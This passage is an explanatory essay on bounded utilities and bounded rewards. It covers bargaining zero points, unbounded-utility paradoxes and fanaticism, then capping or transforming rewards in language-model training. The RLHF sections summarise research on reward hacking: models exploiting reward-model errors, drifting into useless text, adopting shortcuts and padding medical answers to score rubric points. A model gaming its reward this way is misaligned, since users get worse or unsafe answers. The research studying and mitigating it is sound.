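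Zero points based on what happens when people fail to agree also reward threats. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar, and utility equals money. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product is highest when they split the dollar evenly. Now suppose one of them can destroy 20 dollars of the other's money if the talks fail. Any deal then leaves the victim at least 20 dollars above her new zero point, and the product is highest when the person making the threat takes the whole dollar. A developer who uses this method should therefore choose zero points that threats can't lower.

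The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant has developed a broader theory called geometric rationality around this kind of averaging. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* restates his ideas by building a geometrically rational agent from simpler parts. When such an agent combines several people's preferences, it calculates each person's expected utility and then multiplies the results. The logarithm therefore comes after the expectation, and plans can change as they did with the cap.

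Alice and Bob are a couple choosing where to live. Alice values Atlanta at 2 and Boston and California at 1 each. Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 3 and California at 10. If they must choose between Atlanta and Boston, and they pick the city with the higher product of their utilities, they go to Boston, because its product is 3 and Atlanta's is 2. But suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, in which case they will move there. They need to plan where to live if he doesn't.

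| If the job falls through | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 8.6 | 8.60 |

They plan on Atlanta, because Bob already has such good prospects. If the job then falls through, the product for the two remaining cities favours Boston again. A defender of the method would say they should still go to Atlanta, since Bob has had his 80% chance and Alice agreed to the plan on that basis. Bob may reply that he is now giving up a city he strongly prefers because of a job he never got. If he could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, they might both prefer that to the original plan. If he can't, they have to decide whether fairness depends on the chances they had or on where they end up.

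## People who would accept almost any odds for a large prize

Some people's choices imply that they value one thing enormously more than anything else, or that no prize would ever be large enough for them. A system that adds up utilities has a problem with such people even when it doubts what their choices imply. Suppose it is almost certain that Nora values some prize at 10, but gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that she values it at a trillion, or 10¹². The expected value of the prize to her is then

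$$0.999999 \times 10 + 0.000001 \times 10^{12} \approx 1{,}000{,}010.$$

Nearly all of this comes from a hypothesis to which the system assigns a probability close to zero. The system would give Nora the prize even if a million other people each had to lose 1 for her to get it.

A cap of 20 solves this if developers apply it to each hypothesis before averaging. The trillion then becomes 20, and the expected value is 10.00001. If they average first and cap the result, Nora's prize counts for 20, twice what it is almost certainly worth to her.

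More evidence might seem a better remedy. Suppose Nora can give up something worth 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of the prize. If she valued the prize at a trillion, that chance would be worth 1,000 to her and she ought to accept. If the system assumes that people choose wrongly 1% of the time, each refusal makes it about 100 times less likely that she values the prize that highly. That possibility adds a million to the prize's expected value at first, 10,000 after one refusal and only about 1 after three.

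But a system that sets no upper limit must also consider larger values. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that Nora values the prize at 2, 1/4 that she values it at 4, 1/8 that she values it at 8, and so on. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. This is the St Petersburg game again, with hypotheses about Nora in place of coin tosses. No finite number of refusals can make the total finite, because each one shrinks a hypothesis's contribution by a factor of about 100 at most. After three refusals, infinitely many hypotheses still add at least a millionth each.

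### What unbounded utilities conflict with

The St Petersburg game always pays a finite prize, so a player with no upper limit on her utility will want to swap any prize she wins for another round. Beckstead and Thomas discuss this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). If there are two separate games, the player would rather play the first than keep whatever the second pays, yet she has no reason to prefer the first to the second before they are played. She therefore breaks the rule that one lottery is better than another if it is better than every prize the other could pay.

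Paul Christiano shows in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* that the trouble doesn't depend on calculating expected utilities. He proves that no set of preferences can have all three of these properties:

1. Antisymmetry: nobody prefers one lottery to another and also prefers the second to the first.
2. Unbounded utilities: there is an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. An even chance of the next prize, with nothing otherwise, always beats the current prize for certain.
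3. Dominance: replacing every possible result of a lottery with something better makes the lottery better.

The proof starts from a lottery much like the St Petersburg game and improves every result.

| Result | Chance | Replace it with an even chance of nothing or |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Prize 1 |
| Prize 1 | 1/4 | Prize 2 |
| Prize 2 | 1/8 | Prize 3 |
| Prize 3, and so on | 1/16, and so on | Prize 4, and so on |

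By dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one. But it gives a 1/4 chance of prize 1 (half of 1/2), a 1/8 chance of prize 2 (half of 1/4), and so on, leaving a 1/2 chance of nothing. These are the same chances as in the old lottery, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a lottery is worse than nothing if every part of it is worse than nothing, and better than nothing if every part is better. Suppose the utilities are 1, −3, 9, −27 and the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, with both continuing in the same pattern. Multiplying each utility by its chance gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If we pair the first with the second and the third with the fourth, every pair is negative, so the lottery is worse than nothing. But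 if we leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, every part is positive, so the same lottery is better than nothing.

Christiano's last version uses utilities that double in size and alternate in sign, such as 1, −2, 4 and −8, so the contributions alternate between 0.5 and −0.5. Instead of dominance, it assumes that a person who is indifferent between something and each part of a lottery is also indifferent between that thing and the whole lottery. It also assumes that preferences are transitive and that an even mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. Pairing the results from the start cancels them all, so the lottery is worth nothing, but setting the first result aside and pairing the rest leaves its contribution of 0.5, so the lottery is better than nothing.

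The proofs regroup only probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1 in any order. This avoids the problem one reader raised, that rearranging an infinite sum can change its value, as happens with some sums of utilities.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to deny that utilities are unbounded, but he points out that this is a claim about what people want, so theorists may not be entitled to make it. Another option is to say that infinitely good lotteries can't be compared. A person whose prospects are already infinitely good would then not care about doubling the chance of every good outcome. For anyone committed to unbounded utilities, Christiano finds the most appealing option is to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

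Several readers preferred the milder reply of allowing unbounded utilities as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough to keep every expected utility finite. For example, if the system gives probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on to Nora valuing the prize at 2, 4, 8 and so on, the prize's expected value is only 3. This reply is probably the most useful for a developer, because data about other people can show how rare very strong preferences are. But one reader noted that the starting probabilities don't fall fast enough if the system favours hypotheses with short descriptions, because some enormous numbers can be described very briefly.

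A chatbot that chooses among a fixed list of answers with finitely many possible results never faces the infinite lotteries used in these proofs, but it can still face a long series of finite ones.

### Fifty thousand offers

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal. After she accepts 50,000 of them, her chance of getting any more life is less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

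The table compares expected years with a bounded utility function, which scores $y$ years as $100y/(y+10)$ and so never reaches 100.

| Swaps accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected years | Expected bounded utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 9.09 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 | 49.95 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 90.73 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 997 | 98.71 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 9,960 | 99.50 |
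| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 99,501 | 99.49 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ | almost 0 |

Someone who maximises expected years accepts every offer, while someone with the bounded function stops after accepting four and almost certainly gets 10,000 years. But she turns down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1% cut in her chances, and would turn down even a billion times as many. A higher limit would only delay such a refusal.

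Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking lotteries has at least one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory ranks any sure prize, however good, below any chance, however small, of a sufficiently large finite prize. A timid theory sometimes ranks a chance of one prize above a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however strictly we define "slightly" and no matter how large the second prize is. A non-transitive theory sometimes ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

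The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize will always make up for a slight cut in probability. A series of such cuts can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last lottery must be better than the sure prize at the start, which makes the theory reckless. The argument doesn't assume expected utility theory, so it also applies to theories that use other formulas.

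### What a bound costs

Capping utilities makes a theory timid, which Beckstead and Thomas think is worse than it looks. One of their arguments starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose that, under a timid theory, a 9.9% chance of saving more lives is no better than this raffle, however many lives it would save. Now change the raffle so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save only 999. This is clearly an improvement, because a win nearly always saves ten times as many people and never saves more than one fewer. After 1,000 changes of this kind, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and the other 1% of wins save nobody. Under the timid theory, the result of these 1,000 clear improvements is no better than the original raffle.

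Timidity can also affect decisions with ordinary odds. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years would bring someone's utility almost to its upper limit. She is offered a coin toss that gives her those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years would add so little utility that she would refuse the larger prize if it also meant one more second of misery on tails.

A bound doesn't rule out every strange long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't fully exclude a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already close to its upper limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas helping even a few people adds much more if the past was terrible. A bounded theory may therefore favour a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

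These objections amount to a serious defence of recklessness. Fanaticism is another name for much the same view, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Hayden Wilkinson's paper *In Defence of Fanaticism* adds that rejecting it can make decisions depend on tiny differences in probability and on distant events that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas also suggest that our dislike of reckless choices may be unreliable, because people find enormous numbers hard to grasp and anyone who offered us a tiny chance of a vast prize in real life would probably be lying.

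The defence is strongest for goods such as lives saved. If each life matters equally, it is hard to see why the billionth should matter less than the first. The defence is weaker for one person's satisfaction, which more plausibly has a limit, though Beckstead and Thomas doubt even that. A cap on each person's utility avoids part of the objection because it doesn't limit how many people can gain. But someone may want ever more life, and a cap would misdescribe what she wants.

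But recklessness also has drawbacks. Given the modest assumption that an infinite prize is better than a finite one, a reckless theory must rank any chance of an infinite prize above any finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build an excellent utopia but is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If it were reckless, it would probably put nearly all its resources into looking for infinite value and keep looking as long as any doubt remained. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) calls such guidance absurd.

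One reckless person can also make a group reckless. In a weighted sum like the one in Harsanyi's theorem, if one member's utility has no upper limit, the group's has none either, unless other people's utilities cancel hers. Giving her a weight of one in a trillion only means the prize has to be a trillion times larger. Rescaling her utilities to the same range as everyone else's isn't possible, because she has no best outcome to set at 1.

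Beckstead and Thomas use the same theorem to show that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right becomes reckless if she gives any credence to a reckless one. They mention that she could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely. For Nora, the equivalent is to use only the most likely value, 10. That works when the alternative has one chance in a million, but the same rule would also mean ignoring a 49% chance that someone desperately needed help.

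The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox differently, arguing in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can reasonably set a formal theory aside when it leads to bad results. A person can do this on her deathbed, but a developer still has to decide what a system will do when its formula gives bad results. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney argues that people can rationally take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, excluding only the most thoroughgoing versions of recklessness and its opposite. If he is right, Nora may reasonably accept long odds for herself, and a group may just as reasonably decline to accept them on her behalf.

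### Ignoring very small probabilities

A system could treat any sufficiently small probability as zero instead of limiting utilities. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the system would disregard the hypothesis that Nora values the prize at a trillion and use a value of 10.

The result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose the system assigns a 1% chance, well above the threshold, to the hypothesis that Nora values the prize above 1,000. If it divides this hypothesis into 100,000 narrower ones, each with one chance in ten million, it will ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about an even chance of ten happy years, since those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely.

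They propose a better version that ranks a lottery's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. The result no longer depends on how anyone divides the outcomes, but the threshold still causes problems. If it is 0.00001, the theory ignores a prize with a probability just below that, yet a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize can outweigh any sure prize. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. A *Summary* of Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* presents a similar method as the most plausible of its kind, but reports that it can produce circular preferences.

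The worst consequence of ignoring small probabilities may be that a widely used system overlooks real dangers. Suppose a common drug kills one person in 200,000 because of a rare condition. A chatbot that ignored probabilities below one in 100,000 would treat the drug as safe for each user. If it recommended the drug to ten million people without a warning, about 50 would die. A chatbot with a lower limit on utilities would give each death too little weight, but it would still warn users if the drawbacks of warning them were small enough. Christiano finds ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than giving up unbounded utilities, since combining lotteries can push an outcome below the threshold and reverse a preference.

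### Two dollars for one chance in a million

So far the question has been what to do with an enormous utility once a system has inferred one. The inference may itself be wrong. Suppose Nora will pay up to 2 dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars. The ticket's expected payout is only 1 dollar. She may value the prize at twice its money value, perhaps because it would pay for an operation that she can't otherwise afford. Or she may treat the chance as two in a million. Her price fixes only the product of the two numbers, and both explanations give the same product:

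$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 2{,}000{,}000 = \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 2.$$

If she believes that two tickets in a million win, she has made a mistake. But she might know the true odds and still give the chance double weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, on which this can be rational. As Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Buchak thinks that improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better, but not necessarily in proportion to the outcome's probability. Her formula is

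$$REU = \sum_i R(P_i)\,\Delta u_i,$$

where $\Delta u_i$ is the step up in utility from the next-worse outcome to outcome $i$, and $P_i$ is the chance of doing at least as well as outcome $i$. The worst outcome's step starts from zero. The function $R$ rises from 0 to 1 and describes the person's attitude to risk. With $R(P) = P$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

A developer could use further questions to find out why Nora pays 2 dollars.

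| Question | If she values the prize more | If she misjudges the odds | If she gives the chance extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tickets in a million does she think win? | One | Two | One |
| What would she pay after seeing the true odds? | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| What would she pay, before any correction, for the same chance of $500,000, which won't cover the operation? | $0.50 | $1 | $1 |

The last question works because the odds stay the same, so any error or extra weight affects both prices equally. It fails if Nora values every large prize at twice its money value, since she would then pay 1 dollar for a chance at the smaller one too. In that case, the developer needs to ask about gambles with better odds.

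Suppose someone is indifferent between £50 for certain and a 25% chance of £100. Her utilities for £0, £50 and £100 could be 0, 25 and 100, with no special weighting of chances. Or they could be 0, 50 and 100, with chances weighted by $R(P) = \sqrt{P}$, because √0.25 × 100 = 50. To tell these explanations apart, we could ask what chance of £100, with nothing otherwise, she would find as good as a guaranteed £50 plus an even chance of £50 more. In the first case, the offer is worth 62.5, so she should answer 62.5%. In the second, it is worth 50 + √0.5 × 50 ≈ 85.4, so she should answer about 73%, because √0.73 × 100 ≈ 85.4.

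The effect of a cap depends on why Nora accepts these odds. If she really needs the operation, a cap below 2 million dollars' worth of utility underweights a real need. If she has misjudged the odds, the system should correct them and value the prize at a million, which a cap would do only if it happened to be set at that amount.

Misjudged odds can also make an ordinary preference look unlimited. Suppose Nora treats every tiny chance as two in a million. She will then pay 2 dollars for a ticket to win a million dollars, whether the real chance is one in a million, one in a billion or one in a trillion. A system that assumes she knows the odds will infer that the prize is worth 2 million, 2 billion or 2 trillion dollars to her. A cap on the inferred value limits the damage but doesn't correct the error in the probability.

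If Nora knowingly gives small chances extra weight, a system choosing only for her has good reason to respect that. When her wishes compete with other people's, the system should still value the prize at a million, because the extra weight concerns how she treats a chance and doesn't make winning better for her. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle how much a group should defer to her attitude, since she isn't maximising expected utility. Removing the extra weight doesn't always make a cap unnecessary. Beckstead and Thomas point out that under Buchak's theory, a person with unbounded utilities is reckless whatever her attitude to risk, because a large enough prize can make up for any positive value of $R$, however small.

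Developers can reduce the ambiguity by avoiding questions about tiny chances. They could look for something Nora would give up for a 10% chance of something better, then for something she would give up for a 10% chance of the first thing, and so on. Six steps are enough to measure a value a million times larger than the smallest one. Errors still accumulate, but if she treats each 10% chance as 11%, the final estimate is only about 1.8 (1.1⁶) times too high. If she treats one chance in a trillion as two in a million, a single question produces an estimate two million times too high.

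## Bounded rewards in language-model training

Some developers already cap rewards when they train chatbots, for two reasons. One is to guard against errors, since a reward model may give its highest scores to answers it has overrated. The other is to stop one property of an answer, or one group of people, from deciding the result. Most experiments test only whether caps guard against errors.

### From rewards to odds

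The last stage of training raises the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. For each prompt, training therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

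KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The strength of the penalty is $\gamma$, and $1/\gamma$ is the earlier $\beta$, which sets how hard training pushes toward higher reward.

Three steps show why the exact solution holds.

1. Let $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\gamma}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
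2. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \gamma\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \gamma\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\gamma\ln Z - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.
3. Training can't change $Z$, so the best it can do is make the remaining divergence zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$.

Training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the lower-reward one by $e^{(\text{gap in reward})/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the penalty strength. With a penalty strength of 2, a gap of 10 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. If the developer clips the gap to 4, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A stronger penalty would also reduce the factor to 7.4, but it would weaken the effect of small gaps too.

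| Gap in reward | Penalty 2, no limit | Penalty 2, gap clipped to 4 | Penalty 5, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 148 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 490 million | 7.4 | 2,981 |

### Rare, enormous errors

The penalty alone can fail if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose that one answer in a trillion from the original model gets a reward of a million by mistake, although it is no better than average. Training could raise its probability to one in 100,000. Expected reward would then rise by 10 without any improvement in the answers users get, while the divergence from the original model would be less than 0.0002, so the penalty would be tiny. If no reward could exceed 5, the same change would add at most 0.00005 to the expected reward, and training would put almost no pressure on the model to make it.

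In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that some models can then reach any expected reward, however high, with almost no divergence from the original model and no real improvement. A bounded reward prevents this. However, the scores of the two open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, so the theorem describes a risk for future systems more than a fault in those two.

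The bound must apply to each answer's reward before training averages over answers. If a developer bounds the expected reward instead, a tiny chance of an enormous error is enough to bring it close to the limit, so the easiest way to score well is to leave the original model nearly unchanged. Clipping people's utilities has drawbacks whether it happens before or after taking expectations, but only clipping before averaging guards against this kind of error.

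### Flattening rewards for good answers

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive a limit on rewards from their goal for training, which is a model that behaves like the original with its bad answers filtered out. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer.

1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer $y$ is good is $q = \sigma(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score.
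2. Filtering the original model's answers gives each one a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,q$.
3. Training with $\gamma = 1$ on a reward $u$ gives probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{u(y)}$. The two match if

$$u(y) = \ln q = \ln\sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The log-sigmoid transformation scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer it to a reference answer. This score can't rise above 0, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on the original scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Few readers would notice the difference between two such answers, and the reward model probably can't measure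 it reliably.

The transformation limits gains but leaves losses unlimited, because each point of score still counts in full far below the reference. If people would prefer one answer to the reference 1% of the time and another only 0.1% of the time, the factor between them is about 10 with or without the transformation.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, using Anthropic datasets of about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons, respectively. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal like "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the original model's answers to the prompt. A larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2, neither of which was used in training, compared the results.

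The transformed rewards gave higher win rates no matter how far training moved the model. They also produced fewer answers with very high or very low scores. Training on the original scores had taught the model shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a doctor or lawyer. The transformation made both much less common, which is direct evidence that it reduces the exploitation of errors.

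The reference answer was essential. Subtracting its score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, since this shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of 0 gave no improvement either. A score of 0 has no particular meaning, so the reward may flatten while answers are still poor, or never flatten.

The transformation also allowed a weaker penalty. In the helpfulness tests, the weakest penalty was about 0.088 for the original scores and 0.02 for the transformed ones. In the exact solution, training at these settings multiplies the odds of producing the 99.9% answer rather than the 99% answer by roughly 250 billion with the original scores and by 1.6 with the transformed ones.

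*Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) later applied a similar design outside chatbots. Its reward has an upper limit of zero. The reward rises almost one for one with the score below a target and levels off above it. A setting taken from the spread of scores for real samples controls how gradually it levels off.

### Bounding rewards on both sides

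In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) leave out the logarithm and use the probability $q$ itself as the reward. This reward runs from 0 to 1, so it limits penalties for bad answers as well as gains for good ones. Liu and colleagues describe a family of methods, due to Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, that train on an increasing function of $q$. The three rewards discussed here are all such functions.

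| Chance of beating the reference, $q$ | Usual score, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ | Log-sigmoid, $\ln q$ | Sigmoid, $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.010 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. Another language model then compared Gemma2-2B's answers from before and after PPO. A win rate of 50% for the later answers means no overall change in quality.

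| Treatment of the reward | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Merging five reward models into one | 60.7% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Without any mitigation, the reward kept rising while the answers became useless. When asked for introductory slides on chip design in aerospace, the model wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens".

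Clipping did no better than no clipping, but the limits in that version follow the running average, so the upper limit rises when training pushes scores up. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues fixed the ceiling in advance, and lower ceilings reduced the problem. Caps therefore seem to need a reference point that training can't move, such as a fixed number or a reference answer from the original model.

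The log-sigmoid's poor result is harder to reconcile with the earlier success. One difference is that Wang and colleagues compared methods at similar distances from the original model, while Fu and colleagues used a single penalty strength of 0.005. The log-sigmoid's lack of a lower limit may also have mattered, since very bad answers still produce large negative rewards.

With a penalty of 0.005, the exact solution would also still let a reward gap of 1 multiply the odds by up to $e^{200}$ (1/0.005 = 200), a number with 87 digits, so the bound did not work by limiting the final odds. Fu and colleagues offer another explanation, which involves the critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to overly aggressive updates. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance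 of what the critic has to predict. With their own settings, though, the proven limit is a million, so the experiments are the better evidence.

In one study, the reward model's confidence stopped matching the judge's verdicts above about 0.8. Past that point, optimizing for a higher score no longer reliably improves the answer.

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with untreated rewards on four models. Under PPO, the untreated rewards eventually made three of the models worse, and the win rate of one fell to zero. The sigmoid kept all three stable. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily either way. Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 examples themselves, and their judgments roughly matched the automated win rate.

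The sigmoid helped less under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. For Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw rewards and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw rewards (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%). Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their explanation about the critic.

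Another reason may be how GRPO normalizes rewards. It samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If five answers have rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 20, the last gets a normalized score of 2 and the others get −0.5. Capping the 20 at 5 gives the same scores, because the division undoes the cap. Equal-variance rescaling has the same weakness when someone wants only one option out of many.

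Even under PPO, the sigmoid did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mostly delayed the model's decline, giving developers more time to stop training. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, often did as well or better on the same data.

### Several properties at once

An answer can fail in more than one way, so developers often add up separate rewards for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With the usual scores, a strong result on one property can offset a poor result on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness. Another has a 45% chance on one property and a 99% chance on the other. Each answer's usual scores add up to 4.39, so training treats the two answers as equally good.

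Adding log-sigmoid rewards breaks the tie, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities:

$$\sum_i \ln q_i = \ln(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n).$$

If the judgements are independent for a given answer, their product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect. The first answer scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45, so training favours the first, whose score is about 1.8 times as high. The judgements are not independent when properties overlap. If "polite" and "respectful" name the same property, for example, the product counts a single failing twice.

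This limit also applies only to gains. Raising a property from the reference level to perfection adds at most 0.69, while a drop to 10 points below the reference subtracts 9.3. One very bad score can therefore outweigh perfect scores on 13 other properties. That may be right for harmlessness, where one bad score is often meant to override the rest, but it would be undesirable for a property like tone.

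Wang and colleagues tested the sum of transformed scores on helpfulness and harmlessness together, counting a win only when an answer beat the original model's median on both. The sum won more often than the best weighted average of the usual scores and gave more balanced answers. It did so even when the trained model differed little from the original, and when they picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers. Errors in high scores do little harm in those conditions, so they attribute the gain to requiring both properties. This is the clearest evidence that a bounded reward can help combine two goals, separately from limiting the harm done by errors in high scores.

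More recent work uses rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. A confident judge can give one criterion far more weight than another without anyone intending it. Suppose one answer meets two criteria worth 13 points each, and another meets only one, worth 30. The second answer wins by 30 to 26. If each criterion is capped at 15 points, the first wins by 26 to 15.

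Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, propose a cap of this kind, with limits based on the typical low and high scores among the answers being compared. They first tried rescaling every criterion so that meeting it was worth the same amount, but this made the rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because scaling up a weak criterion also scales up its noise. Their cap gave the best rankings of the methods they compared. But they define the correct ranking by how many criteria an answer meets, so they assume that every criterion matters equally.

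*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies training in which each criterion earns a fixed number of points or nothing, so none can earn extra through an extreme score. The total always lies between 0 and 1. A model can still miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice, which can be dangerous in medicine. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with over 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case.

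| Qwen3-4B, medical questions | Score on the detailed checklists | Score on physicians' criteria not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria grouped so that all in a group must hold | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The last row also includes a clause for each group that cancels the group's points if the answer does something seriously wrong, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model helped only once the model had stopped learning. So a cap on each criterion doesn't stop many minor criteria from outweighing a vital one, and developers have to specify which requirements can't be traded away.

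Other methods normalise rewards instead of capping them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) does this so that differences in scale between objectives don't decide the result. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately, but finds that a model may still pursue an easy objective whatever weight the developer gives it. To prevent this, it describes giving the easy reward only after the harder one passes a threshold.

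### Groups of people

None of these experiments tests whether a bound stops one group of people from dominating another. Most bound a score that already pools everyone's preferences, after fitting has discounted the strongest ones. In the Pell Grants example, the answer that mentions the grants scores 1.39 below the one that omits them, and a limit of 4 does not change that gap. If the answer that omits the grants is the reference, the sigmoid gives the other answer 0.2, which is the share of students who prefer it.

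A developer could instead fit a reward model for each group and combine their log-sigmoid rewards. Suppose, generously, that the models recover the students' stakes in a shared unit, with a loss of 1 for the 80% with high incomes and a gain of 20 for the other 20%. The average reward then depends on the reference answer.

| Reference answer | Average reward for covering the grants | Average reward for omitting them | Result |
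|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the grants | −1.05 | −0.69 | Omit |
| Covers the grants | −0.69 | −4.25 | Cover |

The transformation reduces the 20 to almost nothing under the first reference, where it is a gain, but counts it in full under the second, where it is a loss. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good answer the model can achieve, but the two groups of students would disagree about which answer that is.

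## Limiting each person's pull on the result, and what that cannot stop

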